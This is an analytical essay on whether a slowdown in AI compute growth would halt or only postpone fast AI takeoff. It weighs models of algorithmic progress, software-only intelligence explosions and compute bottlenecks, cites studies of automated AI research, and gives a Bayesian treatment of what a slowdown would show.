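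Much of AI progress doesn't come from lower pretraining loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied open-weight reasoning models. Among those with the same loss, ECI scores rose 52 percent as fast as at the frontier of the whole group (95 percent interval, 35 to 75 percent). If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers uncertain, progress would continue at about half speed even if pretraining stopped improving. Some of that remaining progress also depends on compute for reinforcement learning and longer answers.

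The evidence from Anthropic points more toward software. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.3 to 3 times), according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speedup, but *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence for this.

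In a comment on the METR report, nostalgebraist (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, 2024) gives a good reason to be cautious about that explanation. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have helped much. Each lab sped up once, and Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year after OpenAI did.

Horizon growth has therefore not been strictly proportional to compute growth, at least over a year or two. Software progress still needs compute, however. Reinforcement learning and OpenAI's recovery in pretraining both used chips that the labs already had, and neither source of growth can last if the chip supply stops growing.

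### How long before a slowdown shows?

The same delay would work in the other direction, so AI could keep improving quickly for some time after compute growth slows. One commenter on Nesov's 2025 post, probably Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, guessed with low confidence that if labs froze both compute and hiring, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) gives the same lag and links to a longer discussion.

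If compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, the commenter expected AI progress to be obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032, for three reasons. Labs need time to learn how to run much larger training runs and to find data for them, so they would still be learning to use their existing chips when new ones stopped coming. A fixed supply of compute for experiments keeps producing discoveries, with returns that fall only gradually. A company that isn't constantly expanding can also learn to use its existing staff and chips better.

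Training compute has a more immediate effect. Redwood Research estimated that training compute grew about 3.5 times a year and that better algorithms multiplied this by 4.5, so effective compute grew about 16 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, training compute accounts for 45 percent of that growth. A freeze would remove this 45 percent as soon as labs had used up their existing chips, while the 55 percent from algorithms would fade over the following years.

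The second equation from Whitfill and colleagues shows how quickly it would fade. If experiment compute stops growing, the growth rate of A halves after:

**1 / (β × g) years**

Here g is the growth rate of A before the freeze, as a natural logarithm. Thomas Kwa uses values of β between 0.3 and 1 in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026).

| Algorithmic progress before the freeze | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
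|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times a year | 2.6 years | 1.6 years | 0.8 years |
| 10 times a year | 1.4 years | 0.9 years | 0.4 years |

The first row uses Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, which has a 95 percent interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold a year. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) mentions rumors of tenfold yearly gains, which match the second row. A lag of two to three years fits only the slower pace and a low β. If algorithms are now improving tenfold a year, labs are also using up the easy ideas faster, and the effects of a freeze would show within about a year and a half.

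Whitfill and colleagues assume no lag in their forecast because they expect the growth rate of A to adjust within months while inputs grow this fast. That is reasonable if β is close to 1. If β is lower, their forecast has AI progress starting to slow a year or two too early.

### Algorithms that need scale

The lag could be much shorter if many algorithmic improvements are scale-dependent, meaning they work only on large training runs. In an example with invented numbers, Davidson supposes that mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of a network for each token, might save 10 percent of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but make a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. A lab that adopted it early and then scaled up would record a large algorithmic gain, most of which came from having more compute.

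In the model, A would then depend directly on C as well as on past experiments. If training compute stopped growing, a lab's existing methods would stop becoming more valuable, and algorithmic progress would fall immediately instead of fading over several years.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. Patel and Han trained small models with publicly known methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient.

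If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9 times a year. Epoch AI estimates about 3 times a year for language models in general, including much larger ones. Scale-dependence would produce a smaller gain at small scale, but the gap could have other causes. Patel and Han measured benchmark scores while Epoch AI measured loss, and the leading labs' unpublished methods don't appear in their data.

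Davidson accepts that scale-dependence makes algorithmic progress look more independent of compute than it is, but thinks the effect is small. Its size depends on how much a lab's compute grows between discovering a method and measuring its benefit, and labs probably measure every few months, so compute has little time to grow in between. In another invented example, a lab trains with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the new methods seem 3.3 times as efficient, but at the 2025 scale they are only 2.5 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, about a quarter of the apparent progress came from the larger run.

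If a quarter is realistic, scale-dependence would make a compute slowdown reduce AI progress somewhat more and somewhat sooner, but most algorithmic progress would continue at first. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the measurements that would settle the question. To get them, a lab could train models with the newest methods at last year's scale, which costs little compared with a frontier run.

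### A model with automated research

Kwa's model for METR adds what Whitfill and colleagues left out: AI that does part of the research. It is a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model, with 8 parameters instead of 33, and its main equation is:

**dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)**

S is software efficiency, like A in the other model. C is compute, L is human research labor, and f is the share of research tasks AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so human labor per task rises as f rises. The exponents α (alpha) and ζ (zeta) set the returns to labor and to compute. As effective compute (C × S) grows, f follows an S-shaped curve toward 100 percent without reaching it.

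Kwa gives compute between 65 and 88 percent of the combined weight of compute and labor, so compute still matters a great deal. If the share of tasks that are automated, f, rises from 50 to 99 percent, each remaining task gets 50 times as much human labor. But with values in the middle of Kwa's ranges, the speed of research only slightly more than doubles. Tripling compute would have about the same effect.

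In the median simulation, AI can do 99 percent of AI research and development in 2032 (Kwa writes mid-2032 in one place and late 2032 in another). The simulation already includes a slowdown. Kwa assumes that compute grows by a factor of 2.6 a year until 2029 and doubles in 2030, and that its growth rate falls slowly after that. Human staff doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10 percent a year. The date depends most on β and on how quickly automation increases as AI improves.

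Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless people deliberately slow AI down or progress "hits a wall". Progress would hit a wall, for example, if growth in compute and staff slowed around 2030 and nobody found new architectures or a new way to turn spending into better AI.

The model's parameters are educated guesses, and Kwa spent about 15 hours on the project. Kwa also doubts that anyone can test the model on earlier years, since AI automated little research before 2025. Kwa assumes a mild slowdown in compute growth, which doesn't fall to 1.4 times a year, the rate under flat spending, until the early 2050s.

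## Can a fast takeoff happen without more compute?

Kwa's forecast assumes that labs keep getting more chips, but a software-only intelligence explosion wouldn't require them. AIs doing research would find better algorithms, which would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, and those would find the next improvements sooner. If this loop is strong enough, a takeoff that has already begun could continue even if chip deliveries stopped.

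### When the loop speeds up

The equation for algorithmic progress from the last section also works with research labor, L, as the input:

**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × L^λ**

Suppose AI does all the research and the supply of chips is fixed. Algorithms that are twice as efficient let those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L and dividing both sides by A gives:

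**growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)**

Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if the extra researchers more than make up for ideas becoming harder to find. With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, every doubling of A raises its growth rate by 19 percent, so the next doubling takes 16 percent less time. With λ = 0.4 and the same β, each doubling takes 7 percent longer than the last, so algorithms still improve but without an explosion.

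Researchers also need compute for experiments. Suppose the combined research input is L^α × E^(1−α), where L is labor, E is experiment compute, and α is labor's share. If E is fixed, only the labor part grows with A, and the condition for an explosion tightens from λ > β to **αλ > β**. The table keeps λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5 and assumes the first doubling of A takes four months.

| Labor's share of research inputs | αλ | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) take |
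|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.75 | 0.8 months | 21 months |
| 80% | 0.6 | 2.1 months | 30 months |
| 67% | 0.5 | 4 months | 40 months |
| 50% | 0.375 | 8.7 months | 61 months |
| 33% | 0.25 | 19 months | 99 months |

In the top row, A reaches infinity in the equation after about 25 months. Real algorithms would hit some limit first, but nobody knows how far away it is.

Estimates from AI labs are closer to the bottom of the table. A summary on the page for *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives yearly growth rates of 1.3 for research compute, 0.85 for research staff and 1.1 for algorithms, where 1.1 is roughly a tripling. If compute has two thirds of the weight, the inputs together grew at about 1.15, so λ/β is about 0.96, almost the same as the 0.95 that Whitfill and colleagues used. Multiplying by labor's one-third share gives about 0.32, and an explosion needs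 more than 1. If algorithms were improving tenfold a year, as some rumors have it, the result would still be only about 0.67.

These calculations also assume that AI can do every research task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the period before that, when better technology both gets more research out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the human ones can hold back the rest. The model leaves out the compute used for experiments, so it can't show whether a chip shortage would stop an intelligence explosion.

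Davidson and Tom Houlden expect a stronger loop. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), they gave about a 60 percent chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, including gains from more compute. Three years of progress in one would be a large jump but might not lead to superintelligence.

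### The bottleneck objection

The formula with fixed shares is generous to labor in one respect. However scarce compute becomes, enough extra labor can always make up for it. Skeptics think AI research is more like a kitchen with one oven, where a second cook helps and a hundredth doesn't. Economists describe such cases with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights on compute (K) and labor (L), research output is:

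**Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

The parameter ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes the one with fixed shares. If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and output has a ceiling when one of them is fixed. With K fixed at 1, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows, and output approaches (½)^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.4 that limit is 2^2.5, or about 5.7, so research could never go more than about 5.7 times as fast as today, however many AI researchers a lab ran and however capable they were.

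| Labor, compared with today | Research speed if ρ = −0.4 | If ρ = −0.2 | If ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

The −0.4 comes from a study of American manufacturing. Epoch AI cited it, because there was no good estimate for AI research, to argue that a software-only explosion could end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) discusses the argument at length and calls it one of the strongest objections to such an explosion. Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling anywhere from about 2 to 100.

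Even with a low ceiling on research speed, algorithms could improve quickly for a while. Suppose algorithmic efficiency had been tripling every year, λ is 1, β is 0.5, and unlimited labor immediately speeds research up to the 5.7-fold ceiling. Efficiency would then improve 32-fold in about 18 months, half the time it would have taken at the old rate. By then, new ideas would be so much harder to find that progress would have slowed to its old pace, and it would keep slowing until more chips arrived.

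The ceiling also depends on weighting compute and labor equally, which few people defend. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of the note, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a world with today's chips and a single, slow AI researcher. People there could use the same formula to argue that billions of superintelligences would barely outpace that researcher, which is absurd. Labs have added compute much faster than staff, so they may already be short of labor. For ρ = −0.4, reducing compute's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the ceiling from 5.7 to about 20, while increasing it to 0.7 lowers the ceiling to 2.4. Kwa weights compute at 0.65 to 0.88, which favors the lower ceiling.

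### Two answers from the same labs

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to directly measure substitution between compute and staff in AI research. They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to examine how each lab's ratio of research compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

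Whitfill and Wu report σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, which equals 1/(1−ρ). When σ is above 1, labor can easily replace compute, and an explosion requires only that λ > β. When σ is exactly 1, it requires that αλ > β. When σ is below 1, it requires β to be negative, which means ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find a negative β implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion too.

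The first estimate of σ was 2.58 and the second was −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

The two estimates rest on different assumptions about what labs are buying. The first counts raw compute. The second counts experiments close in size to the largest training runs, on the theory that a method tested on a tiny model may fail on a large one. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages, while the largest training runs become five times as big. A near-frontier experiment then costs two and a half times as much relative to wages. Over the same period, labs spend a larger share of their budgets on compute. Under the first assumption, they are substituting compute for labor because compute has become cheaper. Under the second, the experiments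 they need have become more expensive, and they spend more on them because they can't do without them.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab always used a third as much for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore practically constant in their data, which is a serious problem for estimating how much such experiments matter. The assumption also means that the second regression predicts research compute partly from itself, so its excellent fit (R² = 0.98) is weak evidence for it. The ratio also conflicts with Epoch AI's reading of OpenAI's 2024 budget, in which more compute went to research than to final training runs. The first estimate uses better data, but adding the size of training runs to the regression completely changed the result,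 which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right input.

### Getting more from each experiment

Davidson's main reply is that a lab with a fixed supply of chips can still run more experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the lab can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Abundant AI labor could also make experiments smaller, choose them better, stop failing ones early and speed up the code at every level. Most of these improvements have no equivalent in a washing-machine factory, so Davidson doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research.

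Skeptics can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and that better algorithms don't make more of them possible because the frontier moves too. Davidson has a good response from history. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the world could run far fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. But if many improvements show their value only at scale, as in Davidson's mixture-of-experts example, small experiments will miss some of them.

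Forethought's note makes several other points against borrowing ρ from economics:

- Economists usually observe the ratio of labor to capital changing by a factor of about two, and a takeoff would change it by many powers of ten.
- Estimates over longer periods put ρ closer to 0, perhaps because firms reorganize around whatever they have plenty of. Fast AI researchers might reorganize a lab in days or weeks.
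- The data cover more workers, not smarter ones. Eight AI researchers in a survey by Lifland and Kokotajlo gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best.

Davidson also thinks a ceiling below 10 times today's research speed is implausibly low for what trillions of superintelligent researchers could do with today's chips, and settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0. This is a judgment, informed by conversations with AI researchers, and Davidson acknowledges that a skeptic could accept the low ceiling instead. Davidson concludes that compute would probably not hold back the early stages of an explosion but could well hold back the later ones. The table of research speeds is roughly consistent with this. With 100 times today's labor, research is 6 times as fast as today if ρ is −0.2 and 10 times as fast if ρ is 0. With 100,000 times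 today's labor, it is 20 and 316 times as fast.

Davidson estimated a 10 to 40 percent chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, effective training compute would rise at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. That equals about four years of progress at the 16-fold yearly pace that Redwood Research estimated. Davidson and Houlden's later figures imply a roughly 50 percent chance of a jump that large, so Davidson seems to have come to see it as somewhat more likely during 2025.

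### Takeoff through better judgment

The AI Futures Project relies mostly on one of these replies, that AI would choose experiments better. Its takeoff forecast for *AI 2027* assumed no new chips. Lifland explained on the podcast AXRP that the group guessed how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next, then divided by how much AI would speed them up. At five times the speed, three years of human work takes a little over seven months. The scenario itself doesn't limit compute so strictly. In Dean's forecast, the leading lab uses 35 percent of its late-2027 compute for experiments, almost six times as much as it uses to run the AI researchers.

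The group's newer model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, treats experiments as a constraint. It splits research into coding and research taste (choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results). Coding labor and experiment compute are mild complements, with a substitution parameter ρ of about −0.155 in the median case. AI that could write any code instantly would speed up research at most about 15-fold, by Lifland's recollection, because the lab would still have to wait for its experiments.

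Research taste has no such ceiling in the formula, because it multiplies the value of every experiment. A lab with five times the taste learns five times as much from the same chips. The group estimates that the best human researchers have about 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, and it allows AI to surpass them, up to a distant limit.

Each tenfold gain in software efficiency improves taste by m powers of ten, and the next tenfold gain requires β powers of ten of accumulated research. By a version of the earlier condition, if m is larger than β, better taste alone is enough for an explosion, without new chips or further help from coding. The group calls this a taste-only singularity.

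With median parameters, m is about a fifth smaller than β, and each doubling of research speed takes 20 percent longer than the one before. In 38 percent of simulations the doublings get faster, and in 17 percent they speed up at least as much as in the old *AI 2027* model, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes three months, five doublings take about 22 months with median parameters and about 8 months in the old model.

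Some simulations go from full automation of research to superintelligence in months, while in others the intelligence explosion stalls and AI reaches superintelligence only after the lab gets more compute. The fast takeoffs don't all depend on research taste, since compute can also grow in the model. With Lifland's parameters, 26 percent of runs get from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and 43 percent in under three. Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30 and 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs and builds hardware, and because a lab with unlimited labor could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. Lifland's median is two years, with about a one-in-five chance of more than ten.

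In an exchange under the post, Kwa changed one setting, which delayed the Automated Coder until 2040 and lengthened the takeoff from 2.7 years to over four. One of the model's developers guessed that slower compute growth in the 2040s caused most of the difference. A takeoff in this model can start without new chips, but the exchange suggests that adding them makes it noticeably faster in the typical run.

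How quickly AI's research taste improves matters most, and until recently nobody had measured it. For the 2025 model, the group estimated it from how fast AI had passed through the human range in other skills. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites early results from P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans on research problems with checkable answers. Lifland raised the estimate from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, and Halstead chose 2.69. These problems probably favor AI, because a lab choosing its research direction has no answers to check against.

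The same update also made very fast takeoffs less likely. In earlier versions, a discovery improved the AI researchers immediately, but now the lab must first train a model with the new method. Halstead also sets a minimum of six months in a quarter of cases, to allow for delays the group hasn't thought of.

### Learning only as fast as models can be trained

Nesov's *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* describes a scenario based on that training delay. In this scenario, AI thinks 100 to 1,000 times as fast as people but learns slowly, because it acquires deep new skills only when a lab trains its successor, and each round takes weeks to months. Replacing people with AI saves little time, because most of each round is spent waiting for chips to finish the training.

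Nesov sees no easy way around this. Smaller models would train faster, but even the largest current models probably aren't quite capable enough to run the process, and the models of 2028 to 2031 that should be capable enough will be larger still. Chips that generate text faster don't reduce the number of operations that training requires. The speed of learning therefore depends on compute, and Nesov expects compute growth to slow at about the time AI becomes able to build its own successors, between 2028 and 2032.

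An industrial explosion could supply the missing compute. In this scenario, AI makes robots useful for most work by 2030 to 2034, and industry needs three to five more years to produce them in huge numbers. If robot-run industry then doubles every year, its capacity grows about 1,000-fold in ten years, reaching that level between 2044 and 2050. With 1,000 times the compute, a training round that took a month would take about 45 minutes. AI could then do in months what would have taken it centuries, including inventing methods that let it learn continuously.

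This timetable is an upper bound, not Nesov's best guess. Somebody could invent fast learning at any time, and today's chips would then be more than enough for a takeoff. In the comments, Nesov gave a 50 percent chance of takeoff by 2032. Nesov therefore disagrees with the AI Futures Project less than the post's title suggests. Both think a fast takeoff without new chips needs a large conceptual advance or a long series of smaller ones, but they differ on how likely slow-learning AI is to make those advances. Nesov has little evidence that such AI would make them no faster than humanity would. Commenters doubted that new ideas would stay scarce until the 2040s, and one thought investors would fund robots long before the robots were profitable, as they did with data centers.

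In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, points out a related problem with the standard equation. It allows any number of researchers, L, to work at once, so if L is large enough, a lab could double the quality of its algorithms in ten minutes. In real research, however, some steps must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments to run at the same time, but only a technical advance, such as faster chips, shortens a single long experiment. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid duplicating one another's work, which is difficult if they are copies with the same biases.

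Trammell adds a ceiling on how much research effort a lab can use at once and asks how quickly better technology raises it. If the ceiling rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, it doesn't change the outcome. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises even more slowly, automation might make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people because they can share code, logs and memories. Trammell therefore expects a large jump at the start, but nobody has measured what happens after that.

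### Experiments on a fixed budget

In 2026 several groups let AI agents do small pieces of AI research with limited compute. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Years of human effort had brought the record under a minute and a half by mid-2026. METR estimated that a further 1 percent speedup would take about $2,500 of human labor, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI's estimate of the work behind past entries.

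It then gave agents more than $10,000 each and looked for the budget at which people become the better investment. For the best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, this was as much as $3,000, which would buy an improvement of a little over 1 percent if spent on people. For GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 it was zero, because their apparent gains were noise. Beyond those budgets, agents ran out of good ideas faster than people did.

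Experiments accounted for about 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. If labor's weight in the research equation is only the remaining 10 to 30 percent, λ would have to be 3 to 10 times β for an explosion. METR warns that its setup was wasteful with experiments, so experiments' true share is probably lower. The test also covered only one small problem, and its agents worked without people and used models that newer ones have since replaced.

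Other work supports Davidson's view that labs can make do with less experimentation. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) trained an agent to edit the training code of a small model on a single chip. The agent used experiments up to 2.4 times as efficiently when unpromising runs were stopped early. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) gave agents a second model that predicts which ideas are worth testing, a simple form of research taste. These agents needed about 15 hours to match what unaided agents achieved in 24. *AutoLLMResearch* (2026) trained agents on experiments that use little compute to choose settings for experiments that use much more, a skill a lab would need to stop relying on near-frontier runs.

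For a lab whose compute grows 3.4 times a year, a 2.4-fold gain is worth about nine months of new chips, and the 1.6-fold saving from choosing better ideas is worth four to five months. These gains overlap, since both come from spending less on bad ideas, and each happens only once. An intelligence explosion needs such savings to keep growing as AI improves, and none of these experiments followed an agent through several generations of its own improvements. *AutoResearch-RL* concludes that once agents do the research, available compute limits the rate of discovery.

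*Auto-Research Arena* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. It gives agents nine goals for making language models more efficient without loss of quality, and it varies the agents' budgets and how much of the earlier research they can see. Budget and access to earlier research both affect progress, and discoveries made for one goal can give agents a better starting point for another. The paper covers only language modeling and doesn't assess whether the ideas are new.

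None of this measures how well labor replaces compute at a frontier lab, where a wrong choice can waste a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labor, experiment compute, inference compute, training compute and data as separate bottlenecks, and a shortage of any one could stall an explosion. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes that researchers assign compute budgets at random. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as NanoGPT, for a fixed time. If groups with half the compute found nearly as many improvements as groups with the full amount, ρ would have to be close to zero or positive. If they found barely half as many, no matter how many agents they had, a takeoff would need new chips almost from the start.

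## Would a slowdown refute the fast scenarios or only postpone them?

Nobody has run those experiments yet, so compute growth will probably remain the most visible evidence for some time. If it slows, skeptics will likely say the fast scenarios have been refuted, and proponents will likely say they have only been delayed. Who is right depends on what caused the slowdown and which part of a scenario it affects.

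### Date, mechanism and threshold

A fast scenario gives a date for takeoff, describes a mechanism (AI speeding up AI research enough to cause it), and assumes a threshold for the compute a lab needs to build such AI. Any one of these claims can be wrong while the others hold. Williams (2026) similarly argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that each part of the case for imminent superintelligence combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about speed and scale, so a reader can accept the direction and doubt the speed.

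**The date** is the easiest claim to refute, since people only have to wait. When *AI 2027* was published, its team considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their medians were somewhat later. Their dates moved back during 2025 and forward again in 2026, and the latest move was the largest. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on November 10 that they all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. At that point, a lab would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Compute stayed close to schedule throughout, so it explains little of this movement. A slowdown in 2028 would come too late to affect a takeoff in 2027, but it could easily delay one due in 2030.

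**The mechanism** depends much less on chip sales. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, they calculate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, a speedup that comes five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, even Kokotajlo's version of their model put the chance of such a speedup by November at under 4 percent. They published quickly and warn that their modeling may contain errors. The weakest part of the calculation is METR's guess about the cause, because Anthropic may have sped up for other reasons.

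A slowdown could help test the mechanism behind the fast scenarios. The model from Whitfill and colleagues, which applies only if there is no software-only intelligence explosion, predicts that halving compute growth halves the growth of time horizons. If compute growth halved and AI kept improving at the old pace for several years, the mechanism would look more plausible than it does now. A shorter run of good progress would be weak evidence, because earlier compute growth can sustain progress for a year or two.

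A slowdown matters most for when AI reaches the training compute needed for human-level ability. The AI Futures Project describes several older forecasting models that start from an estimate of this threshold. Ajeya Cotra's model converted expected algorithmic progress into equivalent compute and gave a median of 2050. Davidson's takeoff model and Epoch AI's GATE model added AI that automates research, which brings the date forward. In models of this kind, a slowdown doesn't change the threshold but delays reaching it, unless we have already passed it.

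### How long is "postponed"?

If labs still need some multiple of today's largest training compute, the table shows how long they would wait for it at three growth rates: the 2022 to 2026 pace, the pace if chip output keeps growing slowly, and the pace if spending stays flat and only price-performance improves.

| Further compute needed | Compute grows 3.55 times a year | 1.56 times a year | 1.4 times a year |
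|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 years | 5 years | 7 years |
| 100-fold | 3.6 years | 10 years | 14 years |
| 1,000-fold | 5.5 years | 16 years | 21 years |

The wait is shorter if the slowdown starts later. A lab that needs 100 times the compute it has at the end of 2026 would reach that level in August 2030 at the old pace. If growth drops at the start of 2028, the lab would reach it in mid-2035 with growth of 1.56 times a year, or in late 2037 with growth of 1.4 times a year. The delay is five to seven years.

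Better algorithms shorten all of these waits if the threshold is an amount of effective compute. Redwood Research estimates that effective compute has grown about 16-fold a year, and at that rate another 100-fold increase would take 1.7 years. If the growth of training compute fell to 1.56 times a year and algorithms kept improving as before, it would take 2.4 years. If algorithmic progress slowed in the same proportion as compute, it would take 4.7 years. The delay is eight months in the first case and three years in the second, so how much algorithmic progress depends on compute matters about as much as the slowdown itself.

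A real slowdown would probably be gradual. In a 2026 forum post, Nesov estimates the largest practical models at 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) in 2025, 20 trillion in 2026, 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032. The first tenfold increase takes one year, the second two and the third four, so 100-fold growth from 2026 would take six years. Model size isn't the same as compute, but the pattern falls between the table's first two columns.

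In early 2026, the AI Futures Project calculated a much shorter delay, between six months and a year, because the slowdown in its model is milder and AI that automates research makes up for part of the missing compute.

Strictly speaking, a five-year delay would refute a fast scenario, because such a scenario has takeoff happening within a few years of when it was written. But the takeoff could still be fast once it began. It might even be faster than an earlier one, since labs would have far more chips by then.

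### Why the cause matters

Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should change someone's confidence in a view. It compares how likely the observation is if the view is true with how likely it is if the view is false. If the observation is equally likely in either case, it should not change their confidence.

Take a reader who gives the fast view a 30 percent chance. The fast view here means that current methods will lead to a fast takeoff, in whatever year, so a delay alone doesn't count against it. The slow view is that they won't. A slowdown means that new compute fails to double in 2027 or in 2028. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. If a slowdown has a probability of 0.4 on the fast view and 0.7 on the slow view, the reader's new estimate is:

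**(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.12 / 0.61 ≈ 20%**

The table splits the slowdown by cause. The three causes add up to the first row.

| Observation | Probability on the fast view | Probability on the slow view | Chance of the fast view afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slowdown, cause unknown | 0.40 | 0.70 | 20% |
| Permits or scarce equipment hold up construction | 0.30 | 0.30 | 30% |
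| Lenders pull back for reasons of their own | 0.05 | 0.10 | 18% |
| Customers don't pay enough | 0.05 | 0.30 | 7% |

Permit delays would postpone a fast takeoff, but they aren't evidence about whether AI can automate research, because a town council that refuses a data center would do so either way. The longer lead times that Epoch AI expected are also almost no evidence either way.

Weak demand, by contrast, would be some evidence against the fast view. AI that is close to replacing the best researchers should also be able to do a lot of other work that people pay for, so the fast view predicts rising revenue. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from the *AI 2027* team, relies on this connection when it uses revenue as one way to forecast when AI will automate coding. The fast view could still be right despite weak sales, because a lab might keep its best model for its own research, or use so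 much compute on research that it has little left to sell.

The conclusion also depends on the reader's starting probability, so two people can agree on everything the slowdown shows and still disagree about takeoff. A reader who starts at 50 percent ends at 36 percent after a slowdown of unknown cause, and at 14 percent if the cause was that customers didn't pay.

Real cases, such as OpenAI's recent sales, are harder to classify. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, after growing 50 percent between the second and third quarters. Insiders told the Wall Street Journal that customers hadn't increased their spending, which they blamed on the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2.

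This resembles the last row of the table but covers only one company over two months, and customers may simply prefer Anthropic. Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that *AI 2027* projected annual revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but it had passed $100 billion by July. Weak demand would count heavily against the fast view only if the labs' combined revenue stalled for several quarters.

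A deliberate slowdown could postpone a fast takeoff while also being mild evidence that its mechanism, AI automating research, is real. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or pace frontier development because they expect this automation soon, and governments are more likely to agree if they see signs of it.

### Continued growth is weaker support than it looks

With the same numbers, continued growth has a probability of 0.6 on the fast view and 0.3 on the slow view. If compute keeps doubling through 2028, the reader's estimate for the fast view rises from 30 to 46 percent. That is a large change, but most of it comes from ruling out a view that few informed skeptics hold.

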